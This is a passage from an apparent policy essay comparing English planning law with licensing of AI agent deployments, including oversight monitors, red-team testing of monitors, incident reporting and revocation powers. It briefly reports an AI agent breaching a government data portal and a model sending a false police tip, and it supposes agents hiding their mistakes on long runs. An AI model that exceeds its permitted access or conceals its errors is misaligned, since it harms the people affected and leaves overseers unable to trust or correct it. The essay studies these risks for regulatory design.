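| Regulator's reason for refusing | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
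|---|---|---|
| The monitor does not read the agent's commands | Can refuse | Can refuse |
| The company has too few staff to act on alerts | Cannot refuse | Can refuse |
| Runs of 8 hours are too long for these customers | Cannot refuse | Can refuse, if it would accept shorter runs |
| No existing monitor makes unsupervised runs safe | Cannot refuse | **Doubtful** |
| The regulator now opposes unsupervised agents | Cannot refuse | Cannot refuse |

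The broad wording makes 8 hours a maximum, so the regulator can refuse 8-hour runs for particular customers. A parameter plan that allows buildings up to 12 metres high works the same way if the council reserves scale. The council can refuse a badly placed 12-metre block and approve a lower one.

The broad wording also makes the first approval less valuable to the company. The Supreme Court explained that conditions define the risk a developer takes when it spends money on a scheme. Under the narrow wording, the company knows it can sell 8-hour runs once it has a good monitor, whereas under the broad wording it might build its business around 8-hour runs and then receive approval only for 2-hour ones.

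Neither wording clearly covers the case where no adequate monitor exists. If the regulator rejected every monitor under the broad wording, the company could argue that the regulator was refusing what it had already approved. The regulator can avoid this dispute by putting a standard in the first approval, such as "No run may last longer than one hour until a monitor has stopped at least 90% of the attacks in the regulator's test." It would then have approved longer runs only on that condition.

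Planners use a similar device, called a *Grampian condition* after a 1984 House of Lords case. The Lords accepted a condition that barred a developer from starting work until a particular road had closed, although the developer had no power to close it. In the AI version, a company would have permission for long runs but could not use that permission until someone built a good enough monitor. The company would therefore bear the risk that the research fails.

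### Loosening oversight as experience grows

A medical pilot in Utah shows one way to handle the order of release, another reserved matter in the example permission. In October 2026 the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three levels of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions after the AI has made them, and later checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

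Oversight in this scheme appears to loosen after set numbers of patients, without a fresh approval at each step. The state's original decision therefore covers both the strict supervision at the start and the lighter supervision later. This is quick and predictable, and it is reasonable for acne creams if someone can stop the pilot when early results are bad. But reaching 100 patients doesn't establish that the AI has treated them well.

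Even a perfect early record proves less than it seems to. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. Now suppose the true rate is one serious error per 1,000 patients. The chance of at least one error among the first *n* patients is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 10% for 100 patients and 39% for 500. The pilot would then be more likely than not to reach its lightest supervision without anyone seeing a serious error.

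Early results would reveal even less about the worst risks from the AI agent. Acne patients are fairly similar, so results from the first few hundred help a physician predict how the next few hundred will respond. But the agent's most dangerous user may be a criminal who signs up after the company has relaxed its checks. A release plan that moves from 1,000 customers to 50,000 after a fixed number of successful runs could miss that danger entirely.

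Planning law offers a stricter model. A developer building in phases usually applies for approval of each phase's details separately, so the council can see problems in the first phase before it considers the layout of the next. The AI regulator could require a new second-stage application for each increase in users, but if each decision took two weeks, ten increases would add 20 weeks.

A compromise would let the company expand without a new application if it met a stated target, such as stopping 95% of simulated attacks that the regulator ran without warning. If it missed the target, it would have to keep the deployment at its present size and apply again. The regulator would then spend its time on the deployments that missed their targets.

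### Planning enforcement

A council often learns about a breach of planning control from a neighbour, because it does not automatically inspect every building site. Under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, a breach means carrying out development without the necessary permission or failing to comply with a condition. Once the council knows of a breach, it decides whether action is worthwhile. It may ignore a fence that is slightly too high, but order a developer to demolish an extra house.

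| Notice | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of condition notice | Orders someone to comply with a condition | Allows at least 28 days to comply, with no appeal to the Secretary of State |
| Enforcement notice | Identifies a breach and the steps needed to correct it | Takes effect after at least 28 days, and an appeal normally suspends it |
| Stop notice | Bans an activity before the enforcement notice takes effect | Usually starts three days after the council serves it |
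| Temporary stop notice | Bans an activity while the council considers what to do | Starts immediately and lasts up to 56 days |

Ignoring any of these notices is a criminal offence. A council has reason to be cautious about serving a stop notice, because it may have to pay compensation if the related enforcement notice later fails on certain grounds.

The temporary stop notice is the most useful model for an AI agent, since 28 days is a long time to leave a dangerous agent running. Because the agent runs on the company's servers, a regulator could order the company to suspend one tool or one group of customers within minutes. But the regulator could not reverse harm the agent had already done in the way that a council can make a developer take down a wall. If the agent had sent private data to a stranger, no notice could retrieve it.

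English councils normally have ten years to take enforcement action against a planning breach. Until April 2024 they had four years for building work, but the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 extended the period. The time limit works reasonably well for buildings because an unauthorised house usually remains visible for the whole ten years.

Some owners have tried to hide a breach until the time limit for enforcement passed. Alan Beesley had permission for a hay barn in Hertfordshire, but built a house that looked like a barn from outside and lived in it for four years. In *Welwyn Hatfield Borough Council v Secretary of State* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that he could not rely on the time limit because of his deception. Councils can now also ask a magistrates' court for extra time if someone has deliberately concealed a breach.

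### Detecting what an AI agent did

An AI agent may leave no trace that a neighbour could see. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July a Claude model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

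Two incidents are too few to establish how long such delays usually last, and a company that reports its mistakes may look worse than one that hides them. But the incidents show that even an affected public body may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The company has the logs that could identify the agent, so a regulator that waited for complaints, as councils often do, would miss many incidents.

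Random inspection would mainly catch common breaches. Suppose the example permission covers a million runs a day, one of them seriously harmful. If inspectors read 1,000 randomly chosen runs each day, their chance of finding that day's harmful run is 0.1%. On average, they would take 1,000 days, almost three years, to find the first one. They would do much better by concentrating on runs the monitor had flagged, but they would then depend on the monitor they were supposed to check.

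The regulator could test the monitor by secretly starting some harmful-looking runs in a safe environment and counting how many the monitor caught. It could also require the company to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours began only when the company discovered an incident, the company would benefit from not looking, so it should also have to search its logs every week and keep them for several years. Any time limit on enforcement should start when the regulator learns of the incident, because people outside the company may have had no chance to notice it earlier.

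A regulator must also decide whose use of the agent the conditions cover. Anthropic listed the false tip among unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. If the example permission covered only paying customers, a similar mistake during the company's own use or testing would fall outside it. The regulator could extend the conditions to every run that can reach the outside world, including tests.

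The limits in the example permission might not forbid such conduct either. An agent could break into a government website in a ten-minute run with one user and one approved tool, without exceeding the limits on users, hours or tools. The permission therefore needs a separate condition against gaining unauthorised access to other people's systems, so that the regulator can act on the intrusion itself.

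## When a risk is discovered after the first approval

A company can comply with every condition of its permission and still cause harm if the permitted activity turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought. Under English planning law, the council often cannot stop such a risk at the second stage. If the danger falls outside the reserved matters and the conditions, the council can usually stop it only by revoking the permission and paying compensation, unless a statute requires a fresh assessment. The courts established both the rule and the exception in a dispute over phosphates in Somerset.

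### A wetland and 650 homes

In December 2015 the local council gave the housebuilder C G Fry & Son outline permission for 650 homes, a primary school and other buildings at Jurston Farm, near Wellington. The company planned to build them in eight phases. In June 2020 the council approved the reserved matters for the third phase, of 190 homes, and attached ten further conditions.

The site is in the catchment of the River Tone, which feeds the Somerset Levels and Moors. This wetland is a *Ramsar site*, meaning that the UK has listed it under an international convention signed in Ramsar, Iran, in 1971. Homes add phosphates to the river through wastewater and surface water. Too much phosphate encourages micro-organisms that use up the oxygen in the water and harm other wildlife.

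On 17 August 2020, two months after the council approved the third phase, Natural England published new scientific advice warning that phosphates put the wetland at risk. It said councils should permit development in the catchment only if an assessment showed that the development would not harm the wetland. Developers could pass the assessment by achieving "nutrient neutrality", which means offsetting all the phosphates that a scheme adds. The Home Builders Federation, a trade body, told the UK Supreme Court that there was very little scope for offsetting near the Somerset Levels, so the advice was likely to block development there.

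In June 2021 the company asked the council to approve details under six of the ten conditions, covering subjects such as tree protection, surface-water drainage and a cycleway. The council withheld approval, arguing that it first needed an *appropriate assessment*, the check that a project will not harm the integrity of a protected site. The council's provisional assessment estimated that the 190 homes would add 41.19 kilograms of phosphorus a year with nothing to offset it, so the council could not rule out harm to the wetland.

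A planning inspector, the High Court and the Court of Appeal sided with the council. In October 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the company, more than four years after it had asked for the approvals. The judges decided that the council no longer had the power to take the phosphates into account, without finding that the phosphates were harmless.

### Why a statute could stop the homes and a policy could not

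The first of the company's two arguments was that the duty to carry out an appropriate assessment applies only when a council grants planning permission. That duty comes from *The Conservation of Habitats and Species Regulations 2017*, usually called the Habitats Regulations, which protect a network known as European sites.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. The regulations require an assessment before a council gives any "consent, permission or other authorisation" for a project likely to have a significant effect on a European site. Lord Sales held that those words cover an approval of reserved matters, or an approval under a later condition, if it would allow the project to go ahead. A council that missed the risk at the outline stage through oversight, a mistake about the law or ignorance of the science can still assess it later, because the regulations could not otherwise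 achieve their purpose of protecting the sites.

Where the Habitats Regulations apply, the council can agree to the project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be safe. A project that fails this test can go ahead only under a narrow exception for overriding public interest. A developer may therefore hold outline permission for years and still be unable to build.

The company's second argument succeeded. In 2021 the Habitats Regulations did not cover Ramsar sites. Under national planning policy, councils were meant to give these sites the same protection, but the Supreme Court held that a policy cannot have the effect of a statute. A council can rely on policy when it decides whether to grant outline permission, but once it has granted permission, neither a new policy nor new scientific advice can take away the developer's rights under it.

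The council's remaining power came from the six conditions, none of which mentioned the wetland. One dealt with surface-water drainage, but the council could not use it for the separate aim of protecting the Ramsar site, even though some of the phosphates would have travelled in surface water.

Lord Sales explained that the law gives developers this protection because the planning system relies on private landowners to spend their own money on development that the public wants. They need assurance that the authority will not waste that money by changing its position, and outline permission gives them that assurance.

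The same homes, with the same phosphorus and the same scientific advice, could therefore have had opposite outcomes depending on the legal status of the wetland. An AI regulator that relied on guidance would be in the council's position. If it granted the example permission and then issued guidance setting a new safety threshold for something the permission did not reserve, such as the agent's ability to design malware, it could apply that threshold only to future applicants.

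Even the statutory duty applies only when a council is about to give an approval. A developer near a European site who had satisfied every condition by July 2020 could have started work without another assessment, regardless of what Natural England published in August. The development in C G Fry had eight phases, so the council had many later decisions to make. An AI company might get its last approval within weeks and then run the agent for a year. A duty to reassess the agent would have to apply while it was running, even if the company made no further applications.

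### Environmental assessment at the second stage

Environmental impact assessment had a similar gap until 2006. The first Rochdale judgment relied partly on the regulations of the time, which provided for assessment only at the outline stage. Councils acted on the same understanding. Estates Gazette describes two large projects whose authorities received legal advice that they could not require an assessment later.

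One of the two was a leisure complex in Crystal Palace Park in south London. The developer applied for outline permission in April 1997, according to edie, an environmental news service. Bromley council decided that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment. It granted outline permission in March 1998 and issued its approval of the details in May 1999.

The European Court of Justice first ruled on approvals given in stages in *Wells* (2004), which concerned new conditions for a dormant English quarry with a permission from 1947. The court distinguished a principal decision, which sets the limits of a project, from an implementing decision, which settles how the developer will carry it out within those limits. The authority must normally assess the project's effects before the principal decision. If it cannot identify some of them until the implementing decision, it must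 assess them then.

In *Commission v UK*, the European Court of Justice (2006) applied this to outline permission and held that rules allowing assessment only at the outline stage broke European law. In *Barker*, on the Crystal Palace scheme, the court added that a later assessment must be comprehensive, covering every aspect of the project that had not been assessed or that needed assessing again (quoted in Landmark Chambers' *Important ECJ judgments on EIA and outline planning permission*).

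When *Barker* returned to the British courts, the House of Lords held in *Regina v. London Borough of Bromley ex parte Barker* (2006) that the old regulations had failed to implement the European directive properly. Lord Hope said a council might need an assessment at the second stage if it had overlooked the need for one at the first, if the detailed drawings revealed effects that nobody had expected, or if circumstances had changed materially. He thought good conditions would make this less common. According to the extract in Landmark Chambers' *Barker v Bromley LBC House of Lords*, a council can normally rely on the original assessment if its conditions keep the project strictly within what the assessors studied.

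The Environmental Impact Assessment Regulations of 2017 now cover any "subsequent application", meaning one for an approval that a condition requires before some or all of the work can begin. This includes applications for approval of reserved matters. If the environmental information the council already has is no longer adequate, the council must obtain more before deciding. The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 lets ministers replace the whole system with "environmental outcomes reports", and any regulations they make to do so will determine how much of this second check remains.

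An AI law could require the regulator to ask, as a council does about a subsequent application, whether the old evidence still covers the new proposal. Suppose the regulator granted the example permission after testing the agent on office work, and the company now wants to supply it to hospitals. The agent, tools and running times may be the same, but the tests did not cover what happens when the agent misreads a patient's notes. The regulator should ask for new tests even if the application satisfies every condition.

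A regulator may be able to ask for evidence without being able to refuse approval. A council must consider an environmental impact assessment, but it can still approve a project that will do serious damage if it thinks the benefits are worth it. Under the Habitats Regulations, it normally cannot approve a project that fails an appropriate assessment. An AI statute should say which kind of assessment it means. If failing a test has no fixed consequence, the regulator might only learn of a danger that it had already given up the power to stop.

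An authority that can assess a risk later may also be less careful at the start. In *Wingfield* (2019), Canterbury council overlooked the need for an appropriate assessment before granting outline permission, and the High Court allowed it to do one when it considered the reserved matters. In *Swire* (2022), the same council had assessed a scheme before granting outline permission in 2018, but Natural England's later advice raised a problem that the assessment had not adequately covered. The court accepted that a further assessment before the council approved other reserved matters would be enough. The Supreme Court endorsed the reasoning in both cases, but left open whether a council must assess a European site at the earliest opportunity.

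The Habitats Regulations guard against this temptation by making the first stage strict. A council cannot grant outline permission unless it is satisfied that nobody could use the permission to build something likely to harm the integrity of a European site, either before or after it approves the reserved matters. This resembles the worst-case assessment from Rochdale, except that the proposal has to pass it. A strict first stage and a second check work well together because each can catch what the other misses. Regulators of frontier AI would need both, because even a careful first assessment can go out of date in months.

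### Parliament's answer and its exemption

Parliament dealt with the Somerset problem by giving Ramsar sites in England the statutory protection they had lacked. The *Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025* adds them to the assessment rules in the Habitats Regulations. Ministers brought this change into force on 21 May 2026 and exempted any project that received planning permission before 17 August 2020. 6 Pump Court's *Extension of the Habitats Regulations to Ramsar Sites in England* (2026), an article from a barristers' chambers, points out that Natural England issued its advice on that date. Developers had fair warning only if they got permission after the advice came out.

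| Date of planning permission | What the council must now do about a Ramsar site |
|---|---|
| Before 17 August 2020 | Nothing under the new statutory duty |
| 17 August 2020 to 20 May 2026 | Assess the project before any remaining approval that would let it go ahead |
| From 21 May 2026 | Assess it before granting permission, and again later if necessary |

The table leaves out some general consents that have a separate exemption. The third phase at Jurston Farm is in the first row because its outline permission dates from 2015. Clarke Willmott, the law firm that represented C G Fry, thinks ministers drafted the exemption with the facts of its client's case in mind.

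Lawyers disagree about how much of the judgment still matters. The law firm TLT's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 52* calls *Fry* "effectively redundant" because statute now protects Ramsar sites. This overlooks the exemption and the many other concerns that only policy protects. A council still cannot use a new policy on housing density, for example, to reopen an outline permission. The Home Builders Federation's *Supreme Court hands down long-awaited ruling on CG Fry & Son* (2025) was probably closer to the truth in predicting that the decision would matter beyond phosphates, although the federation's members clearly stand to benefit from a broad reading.

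The exemption protects developers but harms the wetland. If the council's estimate is right, the third phase will add its 41 kilograms of phosphorus a year no matter when it received permission. Parliament may reasonably accept this for a limited number of old housing schemes whose builders relied on the law at the time.

The same exemption would do more damage in an AI law. Suppose researchers discover a dangerous ability in models that the regulator has already approved, and Parliament responds with a new test but exempts approvals granted before the discovery. The exemption would cover the deployments that nobody had tested for that ability, and those deployments might also grow after the discovery. A housing scheme approved for 650 homes stops there, but the example permission would let a company with 50,000 users add 950,000 more.

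Clarke Willmott reports that the Act gave no date for the change, and that developers rushed to get their remaining approvals before it took effect. AI companies could move much faster than developers. If a government announced a new test six months ahead, a company could release several models before it applied. An AI law could apply a new test from the day of the announcement to any deployment that has not yet begun, and give existing deployments a short deadline to take it.

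### Buying back a permission

Even when a council can't refuse the details, section 97 of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990* lets it revoke or modify the permission if it considers this "expedient", having regard to the development plan and anything else that is material. For building work, the council can use this power until the work is complete, but doing so does not affect anything the developer has already built. For a change of use, the power lasts only until the change has taken place.

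That last limit would be a serious problem for AI. Deploying an agent resembles a change of use, so a regulator with a power modelled on section 97 could no longer revoke approval once the company launched the agent. Planning law addresses this with a separate power in section 102 of the Act, which lets a council order someone to end an existing use or remove a building. The council may have to pay compensation for that too.

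The procedure is slow. If the owner objects, the order takes effect only when the Secretary of State confirms it, and the owner can ask for a hearing first. Even if everyone affected agrees, the council has to advertise the order and wait at least 42 days.

The council must then pay compensation. Under section 107, *Compensation where planning permission or permission in principle revoked or modified*, the owner can claim for work that the revocation has wasted, including the cost of drawing up plans, and for any other loss it directly caused, including the fall in the land's value. Suppose the field is worth £30 million with permission for 300 homes but only £1 million as farmland, and the developer has spent £2 million on plans since the council granted permission. The claim could be about £31 million, which would be a very large sum for a district council.

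A case in Wolverhampton shows how such a bill can affect a decision about safety. In 2007 a developer applied to build four blocks of student flats close to a store of liquefied petroleum gas. The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, advised the council to refuse. Keymer (2012) explains in *Case Preview* that the council granted permission without telling the Executive and without getting its own advice on the danger. By the time the Executive found out, three blocks were well advanced, but work on the fourth, the closest to the gas, had not begun.

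The Executive asked the council to revoke the permission for the fourth block, and the council refused. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which had to decide whether a council considering revocation may take the cost of compensation into account. The Executive argued that the council should consider only matters related to the use and development of land. Keczkes (2012), in *Case Comment*, reports that the court disagreed, because the word "expedient" is broad enough to include the cost to the public. He describes revocation as a way for a council to "buy back" a permission.

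Keczkes, a property lawyer, welcomed this as common sense, and a council with a fixed budget does have to consider what else the money could pay for. But a serious weakness of the arrangement is that the council, which had already ignored the danger once, had to pay, while the Health and Safety Executive, which understood the danger, would not have. An AI regulator that had to compensate companies from its own budget would have a similar reason to play down a risk it had missed. If a law provides for compensation, the money should come from a separate fund.

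A council can sometimes avoid paying compensation, but only if the original permission was unlawful. Epsom and Ewell council mistakenly gave permission for two houses and three flats, and started to revoke it. According to Lewis, in *Revocation orders, compensation and judicial review*, the council then challenged its own decision in court, in a case led by a councillor, and so escaped liability. New science does not make a lawful decision unlawful, so this route would not have helped in Somerset.

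### Reviewing permissions that already exist

Regulation 65 of the Habitats Regulations comes closest to what an AI regulator would need. When a place becomes a European site, the regulation requires authorities to review existing permissions that might affect it. They must carry out an appropriate assessment as soon as reasonably practicable and then affirm, modify or revoke each permission. The 2025 Act extends this duty to places that become Ramsar sites.

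A council may have to review a permission even if the developer has all the approvals it needs, because the duty to review, unlike the duty in *C G Fry*, doesn't depend on the developer asking for anything. The review does not affect work done before the site gained its protection.

The council can also act faster after such a review than in an ordinary revocation. Under regulation 73, an order that follows a review can take effect before the minister confirms it, so the council can suspend a permission in the meantime. If the minister does not confirm the order, *The Conservation of Habitats and Species Regulations 2017* let the owner claim only for losses that the temporary suspension caused. If the minister confirms it, the normal right to compensation applies, and a specialist court, the Upper Tribunal, usually decides the amount.

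The duty to review is weak because it arises only when a site gains legal protection, not when scientists learn something new about a site that already has it. Natural England's 2020 advice would not have started a review even if the Somerset Levels had been a European site for decades. An AI law should instead require a review when new evidence shows that a model can cause harm, since the regulator will probably know from the start which harms it wants to prevent and learn only later which models can cause them.

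### Three ways to draft the company's right

These mechanisms suggest three designs for the first approval of an AI deployment. Each could be a single clause in a statute.

- **Locked right:** "An approval lasts for its full term. The regulator may revoke or modify it only on paying the company for wasted spending and lost value."
- **Right subject to reassessment:** "If new evidence suggests that an approved deployment could cause a listed harm, the regulator must reassess the approval within 30 days and affirm, modify or revoke it. The regulator may suspend the affected use in the meantime."
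- **Permission revocable at will:** "The regulator may suspend, modify or revoke an approval at any time. It need not pay compensation."

Suppose, as imagined earlier, someone discovers that agents running for more than five hours often begin to conceal their mistakes. The company already has the example permission for 8-hour runs, all its second-stage approvals, and thousands of customers.

| | Locked right | Reassessment | Revocable at will |
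|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the discovery | The regulator pays to end long runs, or lets them continue | It suspends long runs and reviews the evidence | It ends long runs immediately |
| Response to a new minister who dislikes AI agents | The regulator pays to end the approval | It cannot act without new evidence of a listed harm | It can end the approval |
| What the company gains | Certainty for the whole term | Certainty about everything except the listed harms | Permission for today |
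| What the regulator loses | An affordable way to correct its mistakes | Freedom to act on concerns outside the list | Investment that depends on stable rules |
| Who bears the loss | Taxpayers, or the people harmed if the runs continue | Mainly the company | The company |

The locked right is close to English planning law without the Habitats Regulations. It benefits safety as well as business, because a company with several secure years ahead is more likely to pay for an expensive monitor. But it works badly when knowledge changes quickly. The regulator would have to be right about every permitted use when it granted approval, or pay to correct its mistakes later.

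A permission that can be revoked at will gives the regulator the most formal control. But the regulator may hesitate to shut down a product that thousands of businesses rely on, and a minister may threaten to shut one down for reasons unconnected with safety.

The American export controls that cut off public access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026 had much in common with this third design. Neither model had statutory approval, so the Commerce Department could act quickly, without revoking an approval or compensating Anthropic. That speed would matter a great deal in an emergency. Under the reassessment clause, the government would also have had to identify the new evidence and the listed harm, and reach a reasoned decision within 30 days. It would have had no grounds to suspend the models over abilities it already knew about when it approved them.

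Reassessment is the best of the three for frontier AI, but a lot depends on how much evidence is needed to start a review and how much to end an approval. The standard in the Habitats Regulations, no reasonable scientific doubt, would be too strict for most harms. Nobody could show beyond reasonable doubt that an agent with a million users will never leak a private email, so any review would end in revocation. But a regulator that had to prove imminent danger might wait until people had been hurt.

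A sensible statute could vary the standard with the harm. For privacy breaches or fraud, the regulator would have to show that the risk was probably greater than it had accepted when it granted approval. For harms that could kill large numbers of people, the company would have to show that its safeguards were still adequate. In the five-hour example, the regulator could leave a margin by suspending runs of more than four hours and allowing shorter ones to continue. The company would then have 30 days to dispute the finding or improve its monitor.

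### Who should pay

Compensation affects which projects companies start. Suppose the company has to spend £20 million on its monitor, staff and sales before it can serve anyone, and will take in £30 million if the approval lasts. If the regulator withdraws the approval before any money comes in, the company loses its £20 million. With a probability *q* of withdrawal and no compensation, its expected profit in millions of pounds is

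30(1 − *q*) − 20

which is positive as long as *q* is less than a third. Compensation changes the result.

| Chance of withdrawal | No compensation | Regulator refunds the spending | Regulator also pays the lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £7 million | £9 million | £10 million |
| 60% | −£8 million | £4 million | £10 million |

Without compensation, the company would not invest in a product with a 60% chance of proving too dangerous, because it would expect to lose money. With either form of compensation, it would expect a profit and go ahead. Taxpayers' expected loss would be £12 million if the regulator refunded the spending and £18 million if it also paid the lost profit.

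C G Fry, a housebuilder, could hardly have predicted in 2015 what Natural England would conclude about phosphates in 2020, and it had no special knowledge of the wetland. An AI company, by contrast, trains the model, sees the logs and can run tests that outsiders can't. It is usually better placed than the regulator to judge whether its product will turn out to be dangerous, so there is a good case for making it bear that risk.

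The case for compensation is much stronger when the regulator is at fault. If it suspends an agent for a month and the evidence then turns out to be wrong, the company has lost a month's income through no failing of its own. The Habitats Regulations provide for compensation after a suspension in a similar situation. An AI law could do the same, and could also require full compensation if the government ended an approval without new evidence of harm. The risk of withdrawal would then depend mostly on how dangerous the product was, and companies could estimate that risk.

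Refusing compensation can discourage a company from reporting risks it discovers. If its own staff discover the five-hour problem, reporting it may mean losing the company's best-selling product. Under a locked right they could report it safely, but the regulator might then be unable to afford to act. A reassessment clause therefore needs a duty to report dangerous findings, with heavy penalties for hiding them. The law could also refund part of what a company had spent if it reported a problem before anyone else found it. The refund would slightly weaken the incentive to avoid risky products, but earlier warnings would probably justify it.

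Customers would lose money too. A small business that had dismissed its bookkeeper because the agent did the work could be in trouble if the agent stopped overnight. Unless the danger was urgent, the regulator could give customers a few weeks to make other arrangements. Companies should have to tell customers before they sign up that, in urgent cases, the regulator may suspend the service without notice.

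### Weights that nobody can recall

All three designs depend on the regulator still being able to stop the agent. If the company had published the weights, revoking the approval the next morning would stop very little. The regulator could order websites to take down the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, but this would hinder careless users more than determined criminals.

Planning law has no close equivalent to publishing a model's weights. A council that regrets approving a building can, at least in principle, pay to have it demolished. In June 2026 the American government was able to cut off access to Mythos and Fable because Anthropic had not published their weights. If it had, the same order would have cut off Anthropic's customers, but anyone who already had a copy of the weights could have kept using it.

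A simple calculation shows how much the power to withdraw is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious hidden danger, *h* the monthly harm if it does, *m* the number of months before the regulator discovers the danger and withdraws the model, and *T* the number of months before people stop using it anyway. The expected harm is

*p* × *h* × *m* for a hosted model, and *p* × *h* × *T* for a released one.

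Suppose *p* is 10%, *h* is £50 million, *m* is 6 and *T* is 60. The expected harm is £30 million if the company hosts the model and £300 million if it releases the weights. Releasing them would be worthwhile only if it brought at least £270 million in extra benefits.

Releasing a model's weights can have large benefits. Researchers can study the model without asking its developer, and customers can keep using it if the company raises its prices or closes. The calculation may also exaggerate the harm, because potential victims can improve their defences once they know about a danger. If a similar model is already public, one more set of weights may add little risk. These arguments could justify releasing a particular model, but the decision would still be irreversible, and if the danger is a pandemic, improving defences afterwards may be too late for many people.

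Waiting before releasing a model for download can reduce the risk. With the figures above, six months of hosted use would reveal the danger while the company could still withdraw the model. But some dangers would stay hidden until people downloaded the model and removed its safeguards. Testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves during the waiting period, and retrain copies of the model for harmful tasks to see how much it could do.

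The first approval should therefore never include the release of weights among a broad range of deployments. The example permission already excludes it. A reassessment clause would be almost useless once the weights were public, so the regulator should judge any separate application to publish them by a stricter standard, closer to the one for European sites.

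## Changing the conditions under section 73

Section 73 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 lets developers ask for different conditions without putting their existing permission at risk. They usually want to loosen a condition that seemed acceptable at first but has become expensive or awkward. An AI company would need a procedure like this much more often than a housebuilder, because its product keeps changing. If the procedure is too lax, the company could use a series of small changes to obtain what the regulator would have refused at the start.

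### A second permission beside the first

Until 1986, a developer who disliked a condition could only appeal against it. As Holgate explains, this was risky because the Secretary of State could reconsider the whole application and refuse permission. Parliament then created the procedure that is now section 73. Under it, the council considers only the conditions and cannot reverse its decision to allow the development.

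If the council thinks the existing conditions should stay, it refuses the application and the developer keeps the original permission. If it accepts different conditions, or none, it grants a new permission for the same development. The original permission survives in that case too, as the High Court explained in *Pye* (1998) and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lambeth* (2019), so the developer may choose which of the two to use.

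If a condition on the 300 homes requires two parking spaces for each and the developer wants to provide one, the council still has to apply its planning policies and consider practical consequences, such as cars blocking nearby streets. Section 73 lets the council ask for something in return for relaxing the condition, so it might grant a new permission that requires one space per home and a car-sharing scheme. The developer could then build under the original permission, with two spaces per home and no scheme, or under the new one.

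Because the new permission stands alone, the council should write out every condition it wants to keep. In *Lambeth*, a council had barred a shop in south London from selling food. It later relaxed the limits on other goods under section 73, but forgot to include the ban on food as a condition of the new permission. The owner argued that the shop could now sell anything, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and read the ban into the new permission, because a reasonable reader would have understood that the council meant to keep it. An AI regulator should not rely on a court to read in a missing safeguard.

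Parliament amended section 73 in 2004 so that a new permission in England cannot extend the deadline for starting work or for submitting reserved matters. The original deadlines apply however often the developer changes the conditions. A developer also cannot use section 73 if the deadline for starting work has passed and no work has begun.

An AI law would need the same rule for the length of an approval. If the example permission lasted a year and every approved change restarted that year, a company that changed one condition every 11 months would never have to renew it.

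The rules on who decides also discourage developers from using section 73 to avoid scrutiny. *Planning committee reform*, which sets out the government's final scheme for delegating decisions, puts a section 73 application in the same category as the original application. If councillors could have decided the original, they can also decide the change, subject to the same test. An AI regulator could send changes back to whoever gave the first approval, so that its staff could not gradually rewrite what its board had agreed.

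### The description limits the change

How much a developer can change depends on the wording of the operative part of the permission. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Finney v Welsh Ministers* (2019). In March 2016 Carmarthenshire council gave permission for two wind turbines "with a tip height of up to 100 metres". A condition required the developer to follow plans that showed the same height. Five months later the developer applied under section 73 to replace those plans with ones for 125-metre turbines.

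The council refused, but a planning inspector allowed the taller turbines on appeal. She changed the condition and deleted the height from the description of the development. The Court of Appeal held that she had no power to change the description. If she had kept the original description, it would have allowed turbines of up to 100 metres while the new condition required 125 metres, which would also have been unlawful.

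Nobody in court challenged the inspector's judgement that the taller turbines would do no unacceptable harm. The developer lost only because the operative part of the permission specified the height. In *Vue* (2017), the operative part of a permission in York allowed a "multi-screen cinema", and the approved plans showed 12 screens and room for 2,000 people. The High Court let the council use section 73 to approve 13 screens and room for 2,400. This increased capacity by 20%, compared with the 25% increase in turbine height, but the operative part had not specified the number of screens or people.

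A broad description leaves room for much larger changes. *Section 73 TCPA 1990*, an article by the law firm Tozers, describes *Armstrong* (2023), in which a site owner had permission for "a single dwelling" and wanted to build one with a different design. The council and an inspector refused because the new house was materially different from the approved one. The High Court held that section 73 was available because the new design was still a single dwelling, and that the council should have decided whether the design was acceptable.

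Lawyers continued to disagree about whether section 73 allowed fundamental changes until the Court of Appeal decided *Fiske*, the dispute over the Hampshire solar farm. The 2017 permission included a substation, but the developer later wanted a larger one to connect the farm to a higher-voltage line. In 2021 the council gave separate permission for that substation on 6.8 hectares in the middle of the site, so the two permissions now allowed different development on the same land.

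To make them fit together, the council granted a section 73 permission in 2022 with plans that left the middle of the site empty. The permission's description still included the original substation, but a condition now required the developer to follow plans that left it out. Chala Fiske, a local resident, persuaded the High Court to quash the new permission, and the council appealed.

The council argued that a condition could cut back the development as long as the change was not fundamental. Holgate rejected this, because a condition cannot take away what the operative part has granted. A council could not, for example, permit ten houses and then add a condition forbidding more than nine. The only possible exception was a trifling inconsistency. But he also rejected the idea that a condition consistent with the description must avoid fundamental change. Parliament had put no such limit in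 section 73, and a council can still refuse a change it thinks harmful.

*Finney* and *Armstrong* are therefore consistent. A developer can ask for any change to the conditions that does not contradict the description of the development. Charles Russell Speechlys, another law firm, notes that national guidance now takes the same position and sets no limit on how much conditions can change.

These rules would produce odd results for the example permission. If the company and the regulator both wanted to withdraw the email tool because of a security flaw, under *Fiske* they could not do so by changing condition 2, because the operative part of the permission names the tool. Yet the company could apply to raise the limit of 8 hours to 800, because that limit is only in condition 4. The regulator could refuse but would have to consider the request. An AI law should let a company give up a permitted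 use simply by giving notice, and keep the demanding procedures for changes that could increase the risk.

### Two permissions on one site

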